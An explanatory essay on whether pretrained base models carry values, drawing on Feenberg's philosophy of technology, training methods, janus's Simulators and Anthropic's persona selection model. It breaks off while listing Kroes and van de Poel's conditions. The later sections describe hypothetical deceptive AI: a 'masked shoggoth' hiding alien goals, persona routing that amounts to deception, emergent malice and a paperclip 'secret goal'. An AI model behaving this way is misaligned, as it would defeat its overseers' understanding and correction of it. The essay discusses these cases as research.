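# Are Pretrained Base Models Value-Neutral? The Instrumental and Substantive Theories of Technology

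## What is a base model, and how do the two theories of technology differ?

A base model is a large language model that has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. Developers turn base models into chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude by training them further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Some people regard a base model as a neutral instrument that takes on values only when someone trains it to behave in a certain way or puts it to some use. Others think it already leans towards certain values before this further training.

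Long before language models existed, philosophers debated whether technology is a neutral means to whatever ends people choose, or whether it carries values and imposes a way of life regardless of what its users intend. Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, calls the first view instrumental theory and the second substantive theory. Applying either theory to a base model requires some knowledge of how developers make base models.

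### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are whole words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives the example "so long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Common English words are mostly one token each, while the twelve German words of an Einstein title become 27 tokens in the textbook's example. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

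Pretraining is the stage in which the model learns these probabilities. Developers collect a very large body of text, mostly web pages, along with books, code and academic papers. They then adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives this text a high probability. Heintz (2026), in lecture slides from Linköping University, derives the objective in a few steps. A good model is one that makes the training data look probable. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Multiplying that many numbers below one is awkward, so one takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum without moving the best parameters. Reversing the sign, so that lower is better, gives the loss:

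loss = − Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

The sum runs over every token in the training text. If the word after "so long and thanks for" is "all", the model above has a loss of 0.82 at that position, which is minus the natural logarithm of 0.44. If the word is "that", the loss is 2.53. Training repeatedly changes the parameters in whichever direction lowers the total.

The formula has no term for truth, fairness or usefulness. A model lowers its loss by matching the training text, including its imbalances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "he" follows the words "The professor said that" 70 times in the training data and "she" follows them 30 times. A model that gives "he" a probability of 0.7 and "she" 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 at that point. One that splits the probability evenly has an average loss of 0.69, so training moves the model away from the even split. Jurafsky and Martin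 use the same phrase to warn that a model might come to associate professors only with male pronouns.

Developers select the text that a model trains on. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, reports that models often train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and that laboratories gather and filter ten to twenty times as much data as they use. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows which data was kept. Dolma, a corpus published in full, contains three trillion tokens, and Barolo notes that 85.3% of them come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

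### Midtraining blurs the line

Many developers now add a shorter stage, called midtraining, between pretraining and post-training, the training that produces an assistant. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the name, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. There is still no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offers a working one, which covers any phase between the two that uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training. The data is more specialised, typically code, mathematics, and instructions with responses, mixed with some general text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers use the stage to strengthen particular abilities while preserving general ones.

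The clearest public example is Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released along with their training data and intermediate versions. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion, and then training on 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents, depending on the model's size. They deliberately included instruction data and "thinking traces" (written-out chains of reasoning) in the midtraining mix to prepare the model for later training.

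In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) define a base model as one that has been through pretraining but not yet through instruction tuning or preference alignment, the two classic kinds of assistant training. Olmo 3 Base meets that definition, yet it was trained on many examples of a system following instructions. The claim that a base model is neutral because nobody has yet taught it how to behave fits the models of 2020 better than today's.

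### A continuation and an answer

Lambert illustrates the difference between a base model and an assistant with the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continues it with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", and goes on to John McCain, senator for Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute made by post-training the same Llama model, answers the fragment as if it were a question. It replies in a full sentence that Bush was the president, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops.

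Both outputs contain the right name, but they belong to different kinds of document. The effect is more obvious when the prompt is a request. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an example from early work with GPT, OpenAI's model series. When prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the model produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a poor answer to the request, but it would be a sensible next line in a list of exercises.

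Base models can answer questions. Web text contains many lists in which answers follow questions, so if a prompt puts "Q:" before a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:", "Charles" and then "Darwin" become very probable. The prompt determines whether a base model produces an assistant's answer, an almanac or a homework sheet. This flexibility is a large part of the neutral view's appeal.

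### What each stage of post-training adds

Post-training is everything developers do to turn the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers assemble prompts with responses they consider good and continue training the model on them. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but summed over the tokens of the response. The model now learns to match what the developer would like to see rather than what people happened to write.

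Next come methods that learn from comparisons. Annotators, or other AI systems standing in for them, look at two responses to one prompt and pick the better. In a pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the question is whether garlic helps with colds. The chosen response grants that it can help and adds that it may make you stink, while the rejected one calls garlic possibly one of the best natural antibiotics. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that assigns a score r to a response. It sets the probability that response A beats response B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then adjusts the language model to maximise

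average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

The reference model is usually the version that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model towards the same goal directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces human judgement with a program where a program can check the result, for instance by comparing a final number or running tests on code.

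In these stages, it is fairly easy to identify whose values go in. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced an early assistant called InstructGPT, says they came from the labelers who wrote and ranked responses, the researchers who instructed them, and, less directly, the company's customers and usage policies. It also says that these sources don't guarantee a match with the preferences of any broader group. No comparable list exists for pretraining, where everyone who put text on the web and everyone who decided which of it to keep play the labelers' role.

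Post-training is also small compared with the training that precedes it, though less so than it used to be. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT's post-training used less than 2% of the computing and data that went into pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 47 days of base-model training and 9 days of post-training. A later, longer reinforcement-learning run on that model took 28 days on 224 processors, according to Lambert, which is roughly 15% of the processor time used for pretraining. Lambert thinks post-training has mostly drawn out abilities the base model already had, and that it is an open question whether longer reinforcement learning teaches new ones. This argument may not apply to values.

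Developers can train several different models from one base model. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what changes between a base model and its later versions, uses Olmo 3 7B partly because it has been post-trained in several ways. One line of post-training is for explicit reasoning, another is for conversation, and a third applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning. Such comparisons require the base model, which developers do not always release. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, a close competitor to their own model, has no public base version.

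### Feenberg's chart

The two theories of technology come from a literature about factories, cars and power stations. They differ both on whether technology is neutral or value-laden and on whether it is autonomous or under human control. Feenberg (2003) uses these two axes to classify theories of technology in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, a lecture for undergraduates.

| | Autonomous | Humanly controlled |
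|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | Determinism | Instrumentalism |
| **Value-laden** | Substantivism | Critical theory |

Feenberg calls technology "autonomous" if people do not really have the freedom to decide how it develops, because each invention follows from the last by a logic of its own. The term can be confusing in a discussion of AI, since this meaning has nothing to do with a machine acting without an operator.

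Instrumentalism is the view that technology is a tool under human control and is neutral between its possible uses. Feenberg's example is the American slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." He considers instrumentalism the standard modern view, one that most people hold without reflection. Elsewhere, he divides its idea of neutrality into four claims.

Determinists agree that technology is neutral, in that it serves needs all humans share, but they deny that anyone controls it. In their view, knowledge advances, more efficient techniques replace less efficient ones, and society adapts to them. Feenberg finds this view in Marx and in the modernisation theorists who wrote after the Second World War, and says it is usually optimistic.

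Substantivists hold that technology carries values of its own and that people cannot make it serve different ones. In their view, a society that adopts modern technology also adopts a way of life devoted to efficiency and power, and loses its older values. The best-known substantive theorists are Jacques Ellul, who thought technique had become independent of human purposes, and Martin Heidegger, who thought technology turned everything, including people, into raw material.

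Feenberg's own position is the critical theory of technology. He accepts that technology is value-laden but denies that it must always carry the same values, since people can build different ones into it. He proposes opening design to more democratic control.

On this scheme, a neutral technology can still have a value. Everyone in the debate accepts that technology is efficient, or is meant to be. Feenberg calls efficiency a formal value, one that can serve any idea of the good life. He contrasts it with a substantive value, which commits its holder to a particular idea of the good life and excludes others. Money seems formal because almost anyone can use it to buy almost anything, though Feenberg says even money is less neutral than it seems. A religion is substantive. The question for any technology is which of the two it resembles more. For a base model, the obvious formal value is accuracy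 in predicting text. Nobody disputes that developers build for accuracy, but people disagree about whether the model also takes on more substantive values.

*Critical Theory of Technology*, by Feenberg, accuses both theories of a "take it or leave it" attitude. If technology is neutral, as the instrumental theory holds, there is nothing in its design to argue about, only how widely to use it. If it is a culture of domination, as the substantive theory holds, the only alternative to accepting it is retreat. Critical theory differs from both because it locates values in design, which is why Feenberg calls technology "ambivalent" rather than neutral. Developers of base models make many design choices before post-training begins, so a finding that base models are not neutral would not by itself vindicate substantive theorists such as Ellul or Heidegger, since it might only reflect those choices.

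### What "the model has values" can mean

Much of the argument about base models goes wrong because the phrase "the model has values" can make three quite different claims.

The weakest claim is that the model represents values found in text. A base model that can continue a pacifist tract as a pacifist would, and a recruiting pamphlet as a recruiter would, has learned something about what each cares about. Hardly anyone denies this, and it is as compatible with instrumental theory as the fact that a public library holds both texts. Representing a value also differs from expressing it. *Represented but misread* relies on this distinction in its thesis that post-training changes how models "read out what they represent".

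A stronger claim is that the model tends to favour some values over others. When a prompt leaves the matter open, its continuations take one side more often than the other. Researchers can measure this by running a prompt many times or by reading the probabilities directly, but they have to say what they are comparing the model with. In the invented professor example, a model that gives "he" a probability of 0.7 leans heavily compared with an even split, but not at all compared with its training text. An instrumentalist can reasonably say that such a model only reflects a lean in what people wrote, as an accurate thermometer shows that a room is cold. The reply is that a thermometer only measures, while this model also produces new text, so anyone who generates text with it will get male professors seven times in ten, whether or not they want them.

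The strongest claim is that the model holds values as an agent does, acting for their sake and perhaps even being accountable for them. This raises the question of whether the model is an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* explains that standard accounts tie moral agency to intentional agency, and often to being capable of moral reasoning and responsibility. Some philosophers loosen those conditions. Christian List, whom the entry discusses, keeps the link to intention and argues that some AI systems could satisfy it in principle. Others, such as Sven Nyholm, regard technology as a tool or collaborator under human direction.

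Most of the dispute over base models concerns the middle claim, that a model favours some values. Showing that a model represents values is too easy to settle the dispute, and a critic of neutrality doesn't need to show that it holds them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a technology is value-laden to the extent that it makes some actions easier and others harder, even if it isn't a moral agent. The entry adds that calling technologies moral agents is often just an emphatic way of denying that they are neutral. It also reports that among philosophers who write about this, the view that technology is value-laden "seems the majority position". But they reached that view largely by thinking about other kinds of artifact, such as bridges and speed bumps, and it might not hold for a device whose entire function is to imitate text of every kind.

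The question is whether values enter a language model only through post-training and use. An instrumentalist says yes, because until someone fine-tunes the model or prompts it for a purpose, it contains a record of other people's values and has no lean of its own. A substantivist says no, because learning to predict text brings certain values with it, whoever does the training. A critical theorist also says no, but attributes the lean to the particular data and methods that developers chose, and expects that different choices would have produced a different one. The instrumentalist's answer is the easiest of the three to challenge with evidence, since even one clear lean in base models that came from neither later training nor a user's request would count against it.

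## Why think a base model is a neutral instrument?

When people call base models neutral, they often mean that the models are flexible. This is indifference to purpose, which is only one of four claims Feenberg finds in the word "neutral". The other three concern politics, truth and efficiency. Some of the four fit base models much better than others.

### Feenberg's four claims

A neutral instrument doesn't favor any of the ends people use it for, so its connection with any particular value depends on the user. Base models seem an unusually pure case because they are less tied to one task than even a hammer, which is made for driving nails. The same weights (the model's parameters) will continue a phishing email, a bank's warning about phishing, or a detective story about a phishing victim. For all three kinds of text, the training loss measures only how well the model predicts the tokens.

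Instrumentalists also think technology is indifferent to politics. In Feenberg's summary of the view, hammers and steam turbines work the same under capitalism and socialism, and only cost prevents a country from importing them. Laws and religious institutions are hard to transfer because they are so entangled with the societies they came from. A base model is easy to transfer, since anyone with enough hardware can run its weights in any country and get the same probabilities. But unlike a turbine, the weights reflect what particular people wrote, in particular languages, about the institutions they lived under, so a base model may be closer to a legal code, even though it is easy to copy.

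The usual explanation for this political indifference is that technology is rational. Techniques work because certain causal claims are true, and a causal claim that is true in one society is true in any other. This holds for pretraining as a method, since gradient descent lowers the loss in Lagos just as it does in Oslo. It holds less well for the trained model, because the model learns regularities in what people write, and those differ between communities and decades.

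Finally, the same standard of efficiency applies everywhere. For base models, that standard is loss on text the model has not seen. Two laboratories with different values can agree on which of two models has the lower loss on a given document. But they also have to agree on which document to use, because one model might predict court judgments better and forum posts worse than the other, and efficiency does not determine which kind of text matters more.

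Feenberg thinks these claims lead to the view that people must give up some efficiency to pursue any moral or religious goal. He calls "You cannot optimize two variables" the fundamental law of instrumental theory. According to the theory, values can limit technology from outside but cannot transform it. Someone might consider contraception a neutral technique, for instance, and still refuse it on religious grounds. Similarly, in the earlier professor example, a developer who wants an even split between "he" and "she" has to accept a higher loss. On this view, the sensible policy is to pretrain for accuracy alone and add restrictions afterwards, which is roughly the traditional division of labour between pretraining and post-training.

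The case for neutrality rests mainly on the model's indifference to the ends it is used for, because the claims about politics, truth and efficiency fit the training method better than the resulting model.

### Pitt's challenge, applied to a file of weights

Feenberg describes the neutral view in order to reject it. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends it. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, disagrees with Pitt but reconstructs his argument carefully:

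1. If artifacts embody values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artifacts.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artifacts.
3. Therefore artifacts either embody no values or embody them only trivially.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Pitt's main example is a disputed story about the planner Robert Moses, who supposedly designed low overpasses on Long Island to keep buses, and the black passengers who relied on them, away from the beaches. Pitt asks his opponents to point to the value in an overpass's blueprint. The clearance figure is a distance, and he sees no principled reason to call it a value while calling the depth of the roadbed, which is also on the blueprint, a measurement. He doesn't find values in the finished bridge either. He asks, "do they have colors?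 How much do they weigh?" and says the bridge consists of bricks, stones and pavement.

Pitt's challenge is harder to meet for a file of weights, which contains billions of unlabelled numbers. The clearance of a bridge is obviously related to the height of a bus, but a single weight has no obvious relation to anything, and changing one slightly would usually make no visible difference to the output. If a critic calls the model sexist, Pitt could ask which of the numbers contain the sexism.

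Pitt also asks whose values an artifact is supposed to embody. The president of Virginia Tech may see the university's football stadium as a symbol of prestige, while players see a step towards a professional career and students see everything they like about the university. Far more people contribute to a base model than to a stadium, and many of them would have strongly disagreed with one another. Artifacts also don't always serve the values that people find in them. If manufacturers had responded to Moses's low overpasses by selling lower buses, the overpasses would not have kept anyone from the beach. If a model strongly associates professors with men, a researcher could use it to measure that association and campaign against it.

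Pitt defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, one that motivates action. A file of weights doesn't endorse anything, so by that definition it contains no values.

Miller attacks both premises. Pitt requires that people be able to identify the values in an artifact, but Miller replies that a value can be present without anyone being able to detect it. Pitt never explicitly defends this requirement, and Miller suspects that it comes from Pitt's pragmatism, in particular the thought that a value can't motivate people who don't recognise it. Miller prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking states of affairs by how much people desire them, or by how things ought to be. People can value the beauty of mathematics without wanting to do any. A blind woman might admire great archers and collect their memorabilia without being able to tell a good archer from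 a bad one, and the good archer would still be excellent. Some designs work better because nobody notices them. Bars between the seats of a city bench stop homeless people from sleeping there, and most passers-by never think about it.

This is convincing about benches, but Miller's definition raises a difficulty for base models, which rank continuations by how likely they are, not how desirable they are. A base model gives a high probability to a bully's next insult because bullies insult people. Someone on Pitt's side could therefore accept the definition and still deny that the model contains a value. The earlier reply to the thermometer comparison also applies here. Because people generate text with the model, its ranking has the practical effect of a preference even if nobody holds that preference.

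Miller disputes the premise that people cannot identify values from artifacts, pointing out that designers sometimes write them down. The design documents for a computer-game environment meant to teach girls to program list autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. Pitt could object that these values are in the documents, not in the game. But Miller claims only that the documents are evidence about the game, and adds that all observation requires interpretation. Without theory, for example, J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron would be little more than a report that water drops behaved oddly near charged plates. An artifact's effects can also be evidence. In a widely watched video, an HP camera followed a white woman's face but not a black man's, and Miller thinks failures like this can reveal what the makers tacitly assumed about their users.

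Miller's reply works even better for base models than for bridges. Researchers can study a model's behavior without inspecting its weights, by running it ten thousand times on a prompt, counting the results, then changing one word and repeating. They have also found patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits. Pitt's test requires a value to be at one particular spot in the artifact, which is strange because even a bridge's strength isn't located in any one brick.

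The question of whose values they are is less of a problem than it looks. Miller compares values in artifacts to money. A five-dollar bill is worth five dollars because people share a belief about it, but its value is still an objective fact that one dissenter can't change. Physical features also limit what an artifact can plausibly mean, since a dozen dingy bleachers would not have symbolized prestige. The people who wrote a base model's training text disagreed with each other, but the text still contains their views in definite proportions.

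Pitt's fallback is that artifacts embody values only trivially. He relies on the philosopher Richard Rudner's argument that accepting any hypothesis means deciding how much risk of error to tolerate, which depends on what one values. An engineer considering a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling has to weigh the savings against the chance of a collapse. The ceiling embodies that judgement, but only in the sense that every human decision does. Miller answers that artifacts last. Attitudes to race in America changed enormously after Moses built his bridges, but the bridges stayed just as low. Making the New York subway accessible to disabled people would mean digging much of it up again. This answer fits base models less well, because developers replace them every year or so, though they can last in another way, discussed below.

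Pitt also worries that people who deny that technology is neutral will blame machines for their own actions. Miller replies that arms dealers already use neutrality to avoid blame for what their customers do. The developer of a base model can make either excuse, by blaming the user's prompt or the internet text the model was trained on.

So Pitt's argument doesn't show that base models are neutral. It would apply equally to a toaster, and there is a better argument for the neutrality of base models that doesn't apply to toasters.

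### A model that can write as anyone

That defence starts from the range of writers a base model can imitate. Its best-known statement is *Simulators*, an essay published in September 2022 under the name janus. Earlier writing about the dangers of AI had mostly imagined a system that pursues a goal. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, did not seem to pursue a goal, although it could write convincingly as people who did.

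The essay compares GPT with several kinds of AI from that earlier literature. Agents pursue objectives, oracles give true answers, genies carry out commands, and tools perform one specific task, as Google Maps does. GPT can behave like any of them with the right prompt, but training did not optimise it to be any of them. janus denies that GPT is a tool because it is not committed to a task. The essay is still useful to instrumentalists, because this lack of commitment makes GPT more neutral than Google Maps by Feenberg's first criterion.

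Janus proposes the word "simulator" for the model and "simulacra" for the characters and processes that appear in its text, and compares the model to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student and not to the laws of physics, even though those laws governed every movement of the student's pen. The same laws govern a student who passes. By the same reasoning, a cruel character in a model's output does not show that the model is cruel.

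*Simulators* turns this into a principle called the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of competence up to the model's own. It extends an older idea in AI theory, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, by adding that agents are in principle predictable. The thesis is very close to Feenberg's indifference to ends, applied to language models.

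Janus thinks we don't need to assume there is an agent behind the characters. The writer Gwern has remarked that people who use GPT for long enough start to think of it as an agent that only cares about playing roles. But an agent that cared about predicting text would try to make the text easy to predict. Pretraining gives the model no incentive to do that, because it scores each prediction against a document that already exists, so the model's guesses never change what it has to predict next.

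The philosopher David Chalmers, whom the essay quotes, described GPT-3 as a "chameleon". *On the functional self of LLMs* makes the related point that base models have no reason to identify with any of the people they simulate. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) provides some evidence for this, citing earlier findings that some post-trained models can recognise their own writing while base models cannot. We would expect this result if none of a base model's voices were its own, but a base model could also have a style of its own and fail to recognise it.

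Base models also seem to cover the range of human writing better than assistants do. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested seven base models against their instruction-tuned versions. The models continued conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads, chatbot logs and task-oriented dialogues. The researchers measured how predictable the human's actual words were to each model, and how predictable the model's own words were. The two were nearly equal for base models. For instruction-tuned models, their own output was very predictable and human text much less so, which suggests that their writing had become narrower.

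This is good evidence that a base model can write in the voices of many different people. It is weaker evidence of neutrality, because the orthogonality thesis concerns what a model can produce, not how often it produces it. A model might be able to simulate every political opinion and still produce one of them most of the time when the prompt doesn't specify one.

*Simulators* calls GPT a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning that the model does what its training objective rewards. It lists as an open question what happens if the training data is a biased or limited sample. Several sets of "laws" might then fit the training text equally well but make different predictions about other texts. Something besides the training text would have to determine which set the model learned, and the essay leaves open what that would be.

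### Operating systems and shoggoths

The simulator view has since become more precise. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how they and others at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, think about AI assistants. They do not claim the basic idea as their own. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper about which individuals, if any, exist in language models, traces it to the simulator framework.

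The persona selection model starts from the observation that predicting text often means predicting people. To continue a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference, and David secretly wants the same job, a model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and robots from science fiction. In the formal version in *The persona selection model*, the base model learns a probability distribution over personas, including hypotheses about whether the character named "Assistant" in a dialogue is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each example of a good response in post-training then works like evidence, raising the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it and lowering the probability of those that didn't. Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled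 *The persona selection model*, describes the Assistant before post-training as "pure roleplay".

The authors are confident that this explains much of what assistants do, but unsure whether it explains everything, or whether the system could still surprise someone who completely understood the Assistant's personality. They set out a range of views, which differ mainly over whether anything besides a persona has goals.

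On the operating system view, which is at one end of the spectrum, the model is a neutral simulation engine and the Assistant is a person inside the simulation. When the Assistant pursues a goal, the goal belongs to the Assistant, and the engine has no more purpose than the laws of physics have. In a strict version of the view, this remains literally true after post-training. In a looser version, post-training can make small additions to the engine, such as a filter that blocks sexual content whichever persona is speaking, but these additions don't amount to a new agent.

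The masked shoggoth is at the other end. Lambert recounts in a lecture that shoggoths, from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, were servants that developed minds of their own and rebelled. In this picture, the friendly Assistant is a mask worn by an alien agent whose goals people can't discern, and the agent plays the Assistant only as long as doing so serves its goals. People who understood the mask would then still know little about what the system might do in an unfamiliar situation.

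Between these extremes, the model might contain a simple router that chooses between personas. If a company trains an assistant to keep users engaged, the model could learn to switch to a livelier persona when it estimates that the user is getting bored. The system as a whole would then act as if it wanted to keep the user online, even though none of the personas did. A router could also produce something like deception without any persona lying. If a company trains its assistant to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, the model might switch to a persona whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up, and that persona would sincerely deny knowing about them.

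Other intermediate views add more characters instead of an alien. A human-like "actor" persona might be playing the Assistant, and might distort the part for its own reasons, as an actor playing Hamlet could add a line asking for higher wages. Or the model might be simulating a whole story in which the Assistant is only one character. If the story resembles *Breaking Bad*, the plot could lead a helpful Assistant to become corrupt later, even if it never planned to.

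In the operating system view, a base model is neutral in the sense that the engine has no goals of its own. It can still produce some kinds of person more often than others, and Marks and colleagues think that it does. They gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about its "secret goal", and it continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal, and conclude that the model drew on fictional AIs in its pretraining data. They also want developers to add stories about admirable AIs to the training text, which would be pointless if all personas were already equally available.

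The same paper mentions that text about earlier chatbots gets into the training data of later models and appears to influence the personas of current assistants. This gives base models some of the durability that Miller finds in bridges, since a developer can retire a model within a year but later models can still learn from the web pages about it.

The dispute over completeness is mostly about assistants. Marks and colleagues report, without further argument, that people typically regard base models as predictors without agency. In a footnote, they set aside "especially extreme views" on which the base model is already an agent that uses prediction for its own ends. Janus argues against such views on the grounds that pretraining never rewards a model for the consequences of its output. This is a good argument about what training encourages, but it can't guarantee what training produces,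 which janus also lists as an open question.

One experiment compares an assistant directly with its base model. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the assistant gets a pleasant problem about the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and if it lands tails, the assistant must write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the result, and the model continues it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, which changed the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, it consistently gave a higher probability to the side that led to the preferred task. Its base model typically gave that side a probability of around 50%.

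An instrumentalist can fairly cite this as a case of a preference appearing after pretraining. But the researchers chose the tasks from a list of what the finished assistant likes and dislikes, so the experiment could show only that the base model lacks those preferences. The text also describes a coin flip, so 50% is the right prediction. A base model with strong political leanings could easily pass this test.

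The assistant's result may arise because the model itself has absorbed the Assistant's preferences, as the shoggoth view holds, or because the Assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes. Dumas favours a middle position, in which the simulator runs the Assistant but the Assistant also has some power over the simulator. Dumas compares this with stories by base models, reported by janus, in which a character produces a magic book and announces that whatever it contains will come true. The character then writes in the book, and the words influence the rest of the story because they are now part of the text that the model is continuing. In that case the character gets the ending it wants, even though the base model has no preference about how the story ends.

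*The persona selection model* cites experiments in which models trained to write insecure code began to express malice on unrelated subjects, and explains that the training made a malicious persona more probable. A commenter doubted that the theory predicts much, arguing that most people who write insecure code are well-meaning and badly taught, so the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. A co-author replied that the code inserted vulnerabilities for no apparent reason, which careless programmers rarely do. The commenter was right to ask for predictions made in advance. But both sides were arguing about how common malicious programmers are, compared with careless ones, among the personas the model had learned, and neither assumed that the personas start out equally probable.

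### What the default does to neutrality

A small invented example shows what unequal personas mean for neutrality. Suppose that the text so far asks whether a student should report a friend who cheated in an exam, and that a base model has two personas who might answer. Persona A is strict and says yes 90% of the time. Persona B puts loyalty first and says yes 20% of the time. Given only the question, the model assigns a weight of 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Its probability of producing an answer is a weighted average:

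p(y | c) = Σₖ p(k | c) p(y | c, k)

Here c is the text so far, y is the answer, and the sum runs over the personas k. For "yes" the formula gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%. Kang and colleagues use the same formula for base models, but integrate over possible states of the author instead of summing over personas. *R$^2$A* (2026), which splits the behaviour of prompted models into selecting a persona and acting it out, notes that a formula like this describes behaviour and doesn't require the model to contain two separate parts.

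Now suppose that the prompt places the question on a forum where students complain about informers, and that this multiplies the odds of B by nine. The odds rise from 0.4:0.6, or 2:3, to 6:1, so B's weight becomes 6/7 and the probability of "yes" falls to 30%.

| Situation | Weight of A | Weight of B | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.60 | 0.40 | 62% |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 55% |
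| Even answers | 0.43 | 0.57 | 50% |
| Forum prompt | 0.14 | 0.86 | 30% |

The instrumentalist is right that people can steer such a model. With a strong enough prompt, they can get almost anything between 20% and 90%, the limits that the two personas set. Real models have far more personas and can combine them in ways that no training document did, so their range is much wider.

But the model isn't neutral just because a prompt can steer it either way. It has a default, and steering away from that default takes more effort in one direction than in the other. A prompt has to multiply the odds of A by five thirds to make "yes" 70% likely, but it has to multiply the odds of B by nine to make "no" 70% likely.

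It isn't clear what neutral setting could replace the default. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* notes that the distribution over characters in a pretrained model is not uniform, but making it uniform would not make it neutral. Equal weights give 55%, which is still not an even split between the answers, and the figure depends on how one counts personas. If A is two people, a strict teacher and a strict parent who answer alike, equal weights for all three personas give 67%. Aiming for 50% is just as much a choice, because it assumes the model should answer "yes" and "no" equally often. Many people would accept that assumption for cheating in exams but reject it for whether slavery was wrong.

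The best candidate for a neutral default is the one that matches what people write. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 62% because 62% of comparable answers in its training text were "yes", it has added nothing of its own. Kang and colleagues derive a base model's match with human writers this way, but they have to assume that the training text is representative. Developers discard most of the text they collect. In the example, a filter that happened to remove half of what people like A had written would lower the default from 62% to 50%, and the new model would match its training text just as well as the old one. Whether the default is neutral therefore depends on whether the choice of text was neutral.

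Most prompts leave a great deal open, so a model's default still matters in practice, even though an instrumentalist might also reply that nobody uses a model without a prompt. Kang and colleagues point out that a few demographic facts do not specify a person. If a researcher describes someone only by age and occupation and runs the model twice, it may produce two people with incompatible opinions, because the model's own distribution supplies whatever the prompt left out. Long life stories narrow this down, and Kang and colleagues recommend them for simulating individuals, but someone who only wants a paragraph about cheating in exams is unlikely to write one.

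The example is consistent with part of the neutral view. A base model can still serve opposed ends, and nothing in the arithmetic suggests that it wants anything. But the claim that it has no lean until somebody gives it a purpose is false, because the model has to assign probabilities, and every way of assigning them involves choices. The size of the leans in real models has to be measured. An instrumentalist can still argue that this kind of lean is a statistic about writers and not a value in the model. That argument needs an account of what it takes for an artifact to embody a value, and Pitt's demand that somebody point to the value in the file does not provide one.

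## What would it take for a base model to embody a value?

Suppose two companies each train a base model on the same licensed collection of text, with the same code and the same random starting values, so they end up with identical weights. The collection includes thousands of workplace forum threads, and both models tend to produce text that favors employers. Given a question about what a worker should do about a fault that endangers customers, they produce advice to keep quiet one time in five. One company licensed the collection because it was cheap, and nobody there has noticed this tendency. The founders of the other company believe that people owe their employers loyalty. They trained small models on several collections and licensed this one because it produced the tendency they wanted.

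We can call the results the accidental model and the planned model. Nobody who had only the two files could tell which company had made which. The story is invented, but unplanned leans are common. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that a model trained on metaphors, idioms and stories learns the cultural assumptions they carry, "whether intended or not". Whether either model embodies a value depends on what embodying a value requires, and philosophers disagree about whether the maker's purpose is part of it.

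### Sea dikes and kitchen knives

Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, make the designers' purpose essential. On their view, which its critics call the intentional-history account, an artifact embodies a value V under these conditions:

1. Its designers made it for the sake of V.
2. The properties they gave it can achieve or contribute to V in appropriate circumstances.
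3. It can do so because they designed it for V.

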